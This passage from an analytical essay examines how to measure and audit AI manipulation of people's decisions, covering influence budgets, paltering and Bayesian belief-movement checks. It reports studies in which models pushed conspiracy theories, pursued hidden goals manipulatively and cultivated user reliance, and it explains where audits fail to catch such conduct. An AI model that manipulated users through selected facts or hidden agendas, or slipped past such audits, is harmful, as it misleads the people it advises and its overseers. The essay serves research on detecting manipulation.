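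This supports the idea that reliance can grow with use, but it doesn't provide the growth rate for Oberman's equation, because the equation needs the probability that a person follows the next message and Kirk and colleagues collected ratings. *When LLMs Manipulate*, a much smaller study by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), is consistent with the same idea. It found slower recovery after repeated manipulation, but it relies on measures that the researchers devised themselves.

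### Testing accumulation directly

None of these experiments varies the number of nudges towards one real decision and then records what people decide. Moore and colleagues came close in another part of their study, where 106 people discussed decisions from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Talking with GPT-5 shifted their views significantly more than conversations on unrelated topics shifted those of a nine-person control group. But the study again measured ratings and didn't check whether anyone left their job.

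A direct test may not need many people. In the models of the job decision, 100 remarks raise a 50% chance of accepting to 99.3% if they add up in full, but only to 62% if each push fades by a tenth per step. By the rule of thumb, about 20 people per group would be enough to tell these outcomes apart. Distinguishing the fading model from the one in which her leaning also wanders, which gives 69%, would take about 740 per group. But each participant would have to hear 100 remarks about a decision that matters to her, possibly over months, and experimenters would need a good reason to try to change that decision.

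Testing remarks in pairs is quicker for each participant but can require far more people. It takes four groups, who hear neither remark, only the first, only the second, or both. If the second remark is 5% weaker after the first, the difference is 0.0025 in log-odds, which takes about 20 million people in each group to detect. Yet over 100 remarks, the total shift in log-odds is about 1 if each remark is 5% weaker than the last, and about 130 if each is 5% stronger. A strong interaction, like that between the two remarks about the clinic, would show up with a handful of people in each group, but only if the experimenter happened to test that pair out of the 4,950 that 100 remarks form.

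The direct test would measure the average effect of those 100 remarks on the kind of people who took part, without any composition theorem. It would therefore replace the accounting rather than supply a number to use in it. With 20 people per group, it would also almost certainly miss a sequence of remarks that leaves most people unmoved but leads one person in 1,000 to make a ruinous decision.

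## Why good advice and manipulation cost the same

Even if experiments could measure every nudge exactly, an influence budget would track only how much the AI changed a person's choice, not how the AI changed it or whether she was right to change it.

For instance, a patient thinks there is a 50% chance she has a condition that an operation would cure, and her chance of agreeing to the operation matches that belief. Her assistant then passes on a true test result that is 20 times as likely if she has the condition as if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the odds she gives to having the condition should rise by a factor of 20. Her chance of agreeing then rises to 95.2%, and her log-odds of agreeing rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, the same as 60 nudges of 0.05 each.

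With a budget of 1.0, the assistant would have to withhold the test result but could still tell her 20 times how brave she would be to go ahead. If each compliment adds 0.05, her chance of agreeing rises to 73% without any evidence. Raising the budget doesn't help, because any budget large enough for the test result also allows 60 compliments. A cap on reliance has the same flaw, because Oberman counts good and bad advice alike.

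How far advice shifts a person's beliefs is a poor guide to whether the advice is honest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the AI argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, so their ratings would not have identified it as the manipulative one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a related study of political views, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

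A cap on single shifts may also restrict people most where they already move too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this carries over to advice, the patient will probably move by less than 3.0 after the test result, and a strict cap would block even that smaller shift.

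### Why privacy largely escapes the objection

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes an older approach that compares what an observer knows about someone before and after a data release. Under that approach, a study showing that smoking causes cancer violates the privacy of every smoker, including those born after the study ended, because readers can infer that each smoker's risk of cancer is higher.

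Differential privacy avoids this, as in the earlier example of John and the red wine, because it compares releases from two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A general finding, such as the link between smoking and cancer, appears in both releases, so it adds nothing to the difference.

The noise can hide one record without obscuring the general finding because the finding rests on many records. A standard way to publish a count with an epsilon of 0.05 adds noise that averages about 20 in size. One person adds only 1 to the count, so the noise is far larger than their contribution, but in a study of 10,000 people it changes a percentage by only about 0.2 points.

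This distinction mattered in a dispute over the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues had found that they could predict voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses about as well with the protected data as with the 2010 data, and questioned whether the protection worked. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that these predictions rely on a pattern in the population. The prediction for a voter can change if she moves across the country, even though her ethnicity stays the same.

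Han and Wang challenge this answer in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, pointing out that an accurate inference from other people's records could still disclose something private about an individual. But comparing the two datasets at least distinguishes what a release may reveal from what it must hide.

Comparing a world with an AI to a world without one does not separate good advice from manipulation. When privacy accounting is applied to advice, the AI takes the place of the record. Both the test result and the compliments come from the AI, so removing it removes both. The comparison has the same defect as the older approach to privacy, since it treats everything the patient learns as influence.

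### Charging only for the agenda

The best reply is to change the reference world. An auditor can compare two assistants that have the same information and differ only in their aims, like the careers assistants with and without a commission. The test result then adds nothing to the measured influence, because both assistants would report it. The table applies this comparison to the patient, with invented numbers.

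| The patient's assistant | Her chance of agreeing | Log-odds shift compared with no AI | Log-odds shift compared with an assistant with no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake and reports the result | 95.2% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Is paid by the clinic, reports the result and adds 20 compliments | 98.2% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Is paid by her insurer and withholds the result | 50% | 0 | −3.0 |

The last row shows a further advantage of comparing the insurer's assistant with one that has no stake. This comparison shows that the insurer's assistant has moved her as much as the test result would have, while a comparison with no AI shows no influence. An auditor could measure these differences in people's choices or bound them from the assistants' messages alone.

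An auditor who compares the two assistants can miss an agenda they share. Oberman studies an advisor rewarded for the user's approval in each round. Such an advisor may gain by making the user more reliant on it. In one example, the advisor's best strategy includes cultivating reliance when a session lasts 16 rounds but not when it lasts 15. If a company trains both assistants for approval and deploys them in equally long sessions, both may cultivate reliance, and the auditor will find no difference between them.

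An assistant's behaviour can also differ from its instructions. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6 but fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The auditor therefore has to compare the assistants' behaviour rather than their instructions.

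Counting an AI's agenda against the budget also doesn't distinguish good agendas from bad ones. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the participants' conspiracy claims as false, so the AI that argued against those claims was mostly correcting errors. It would still have used about as much budget as the AI that promoted them, when both are compared with an assistant that had no aim.

### When every statement is true

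Exempting true statements from the budget would still allow manipulation, because an assistant can mislead by choosing which true statements to make, a practice known as paltering.

Suppose there are 20 true facts about the job in the other city, ten for and ten against, and each moves the woman's log-odds by 0.3. The assistant has time to mention ten. An assistant with no stake picks ten at random, while one that earns a commission picks the ten favourable ones. Those ten add 3.0 to her log-odds and raise her chance of accepting from 50% to 95.3%, about as far as the test result moved the patient. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, but the comparison of aims would detect the biased selection, because an assistant with no stake would choose those ten facts only once in 184,756 conversations.

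Costello and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. In conversations promoting a conspiracy, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.55. The AI remained about as effective at arguing against conspiracies.

Part of that drop came from conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory as instructed. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction. A few of its claims were still false, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of true facts. But even without the accuracy instruction, the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief substantially. Much of the persuasion probably came from selecting facts and leaving out context.

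Comparing aims detects selective use of facts only if the reference assistant selects facts well. Picking facts at random seems fair for a job with the same number of points on each side. But for a conspiracy theory that is almost certainly false, giving both sides equal time would mislead people. Someone has to decide which facts matter most, so the dispute over neutral baselines continues as a dispute over what a fair adviser would mention.

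The effect of selection also depends on whether the listener knows about it. If the woman knew that the assistant would mention only favourable facts, hearing ten of them would tell her little, since most jobs have ten good points. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of disclosure with 488 people who sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some participants, the chat interface pointed out manipulative tactics and the incentives behind them. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's aim than the others' did. But everyone talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also weaken honest advice.

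### How Google DeepMind measured manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures the method of influence separately from its effect. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. By this definition, manipulation is a harmful process even if it fails, and it may also lead to a harmful outcome.

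The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, contrasts an AI that gives facts and improves someone's health decision with one that uses fear and makes it worse. Method and outcome don't always go together like this. An exaggerated warning may persuade a smoker to quit, and a selection of true facts may persuade a patient to refuse an operation she needs.

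The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to pursue a hidden goal by manipulative means. Another third talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate them and was forbidden to deceive them. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

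The researchers measured the process by having another language model check replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They measured outcomes by recording changes in belief and offering participants choices that seemed real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The table shows how often the cues appeared in the policy conversations, and how many people who started on the other side switched to the side the AI or the cards favoured.

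| | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue (policy) | 30.3% | 8.8% | |
| Switched sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched sides on an investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched sides on a supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the model given only a goal, but it did not change significantly more minds. Compared with the cards, the manipulative model raised the log-odds of switching by 0.74 and the goal-only model raised them by 0.60, so an influence budget would treat the two almost alike. Across four outcomes in each of the three subjects, the two models differed significantly in only three of the 12 comparisons, two of which were about supplements. Manipulation sometimes changes the outcome, but cue counts don't reliably predict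 when.

The results also differed by cue. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the AI's side, while those whose conversations included attacks on an outside group or attempts to cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt more often when someone was already resisting.

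The cue count also has gaps. The judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set. None of the eight cues covers flattery or the selective use of true facts, so the count could miss both the patient's compliments and the one-sided job advice. King adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the agenda in a separate test with simulated users. When they told the model only to help the user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. When they gave the same model a hidden goal, the share was 22.3%, almost 12 times as high, and when they instructed it to manipulate, the share was 64.5%. Because the users were simulated, the test measured the model's behaviour but not its effect on people's decisions.

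### Judging movement against evidence

Another kind of account would compare how far a person's beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the new information removed. It relies on two properties of a Bayesian, meaning someone who starts from accurate probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule.

A Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident, she should already be more confident today. Suppose a negative result on the patient's test would be as strong as a positive one. Before the test, she has a 50% chance of ending up 95.2% confident and a 50% chance of ending up 4.8% confident, which averages to the 50% she started with.

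Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, build on this property. Write p for her belief before a piece of evidence and p′ for her belief after it. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at certainty, and movement as the squared change in belief. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

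(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Her expected change is zero, so p − p′ and the right-hand side both average zero. Over any number of steps, the expected sum of squared changes therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The test result satisfies this rule. The patient's belief moves by 0.452, which is 0.205 when squared, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.205, from 0.25 to 0.045. Her log-odds shift by 3.0, which would have broken a strict influence budget but is not suspicious under this rule.

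Suppose an assistant takes a user from 50% to certainty with 100 remarks that each move her by half a percentage point. The squared changes add up to 100 × 0.005², or 0.0025, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25, a hundred times as much. The warning sign here is that the squared changes are too small compared with the drop in uncertainty, whereas an influence budget is meant to catch changes that are too large.

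A single case like this proves nothing, because honest evidence can produce the same path. Suppose a surveyor checks a house for 100 possible faults, any one of which would make it unsafe. The buyer starts out 50% sure that the house is safe. Each check that finds no fault could raise her belief by half a point, while a fault would drop it to zero. Half of such buyers climb to certainty, with a total movement of 0.0025. The other half learn of a fault and drop to zero, with an average movement of about 0.50. The average across all buyers is 0.25, as the rule requires.

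An auditor therefore needs many cases to see whether the collapses happen. For 200 independent cases that start at 50% and end in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the total movement should lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. If all 200 users had climbed smoothly, the total would be 0.5. With 20 cases, their method gives no lower limit. The cases must also be independent, because 200 people who hear the same true news about one medicine may all move the same way for a good reason.

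Too much movement is easier to detect. An assistant that keeps swinging a user's belief between 50% and 60% adds 0.01 to her total movement with each swing, without making her more certain in the long run. For a Bayesian who starts at 50%, the total exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, so 270 swings in one person would be enough to raise suspicion.

But people don't update perfectly even without an AI. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by over 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in their predictions than the fall in uncertainty justified. An auditor would have to compare an assistant's users with similar people who didn't use it, or she might blame the assistant for ordinary overreaction.

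The movement rule also doesn't distinguish forged test results from real ones. A forgery that takes the patient from 50% to 95.2% gives the same two values of 0.205 as a real result. If the assistant always forges positive results, the average belief across many patients will rise, which breaks the rule that expected changes are zero. If it forges positive and negative results equally often, the forgeries pass both checks. The auditor then has to find out which patients actually have the condition. About 95% of patients who end up at 95.2% should have it if the results are real, but only half would if the results are forged.

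These checks work for beliefs about yes-or-no facts. Augenblick and Rabin show that for an estimate, such as next year's salary, any sequence of changes could be reasonable unless the auditor also knows how uncertain the person was. Many decisions also depend on preferences. An auditor could check what the assistant led the woman to believe about the clinic in the other city, but has no fact against which to check how much she wants to live there.
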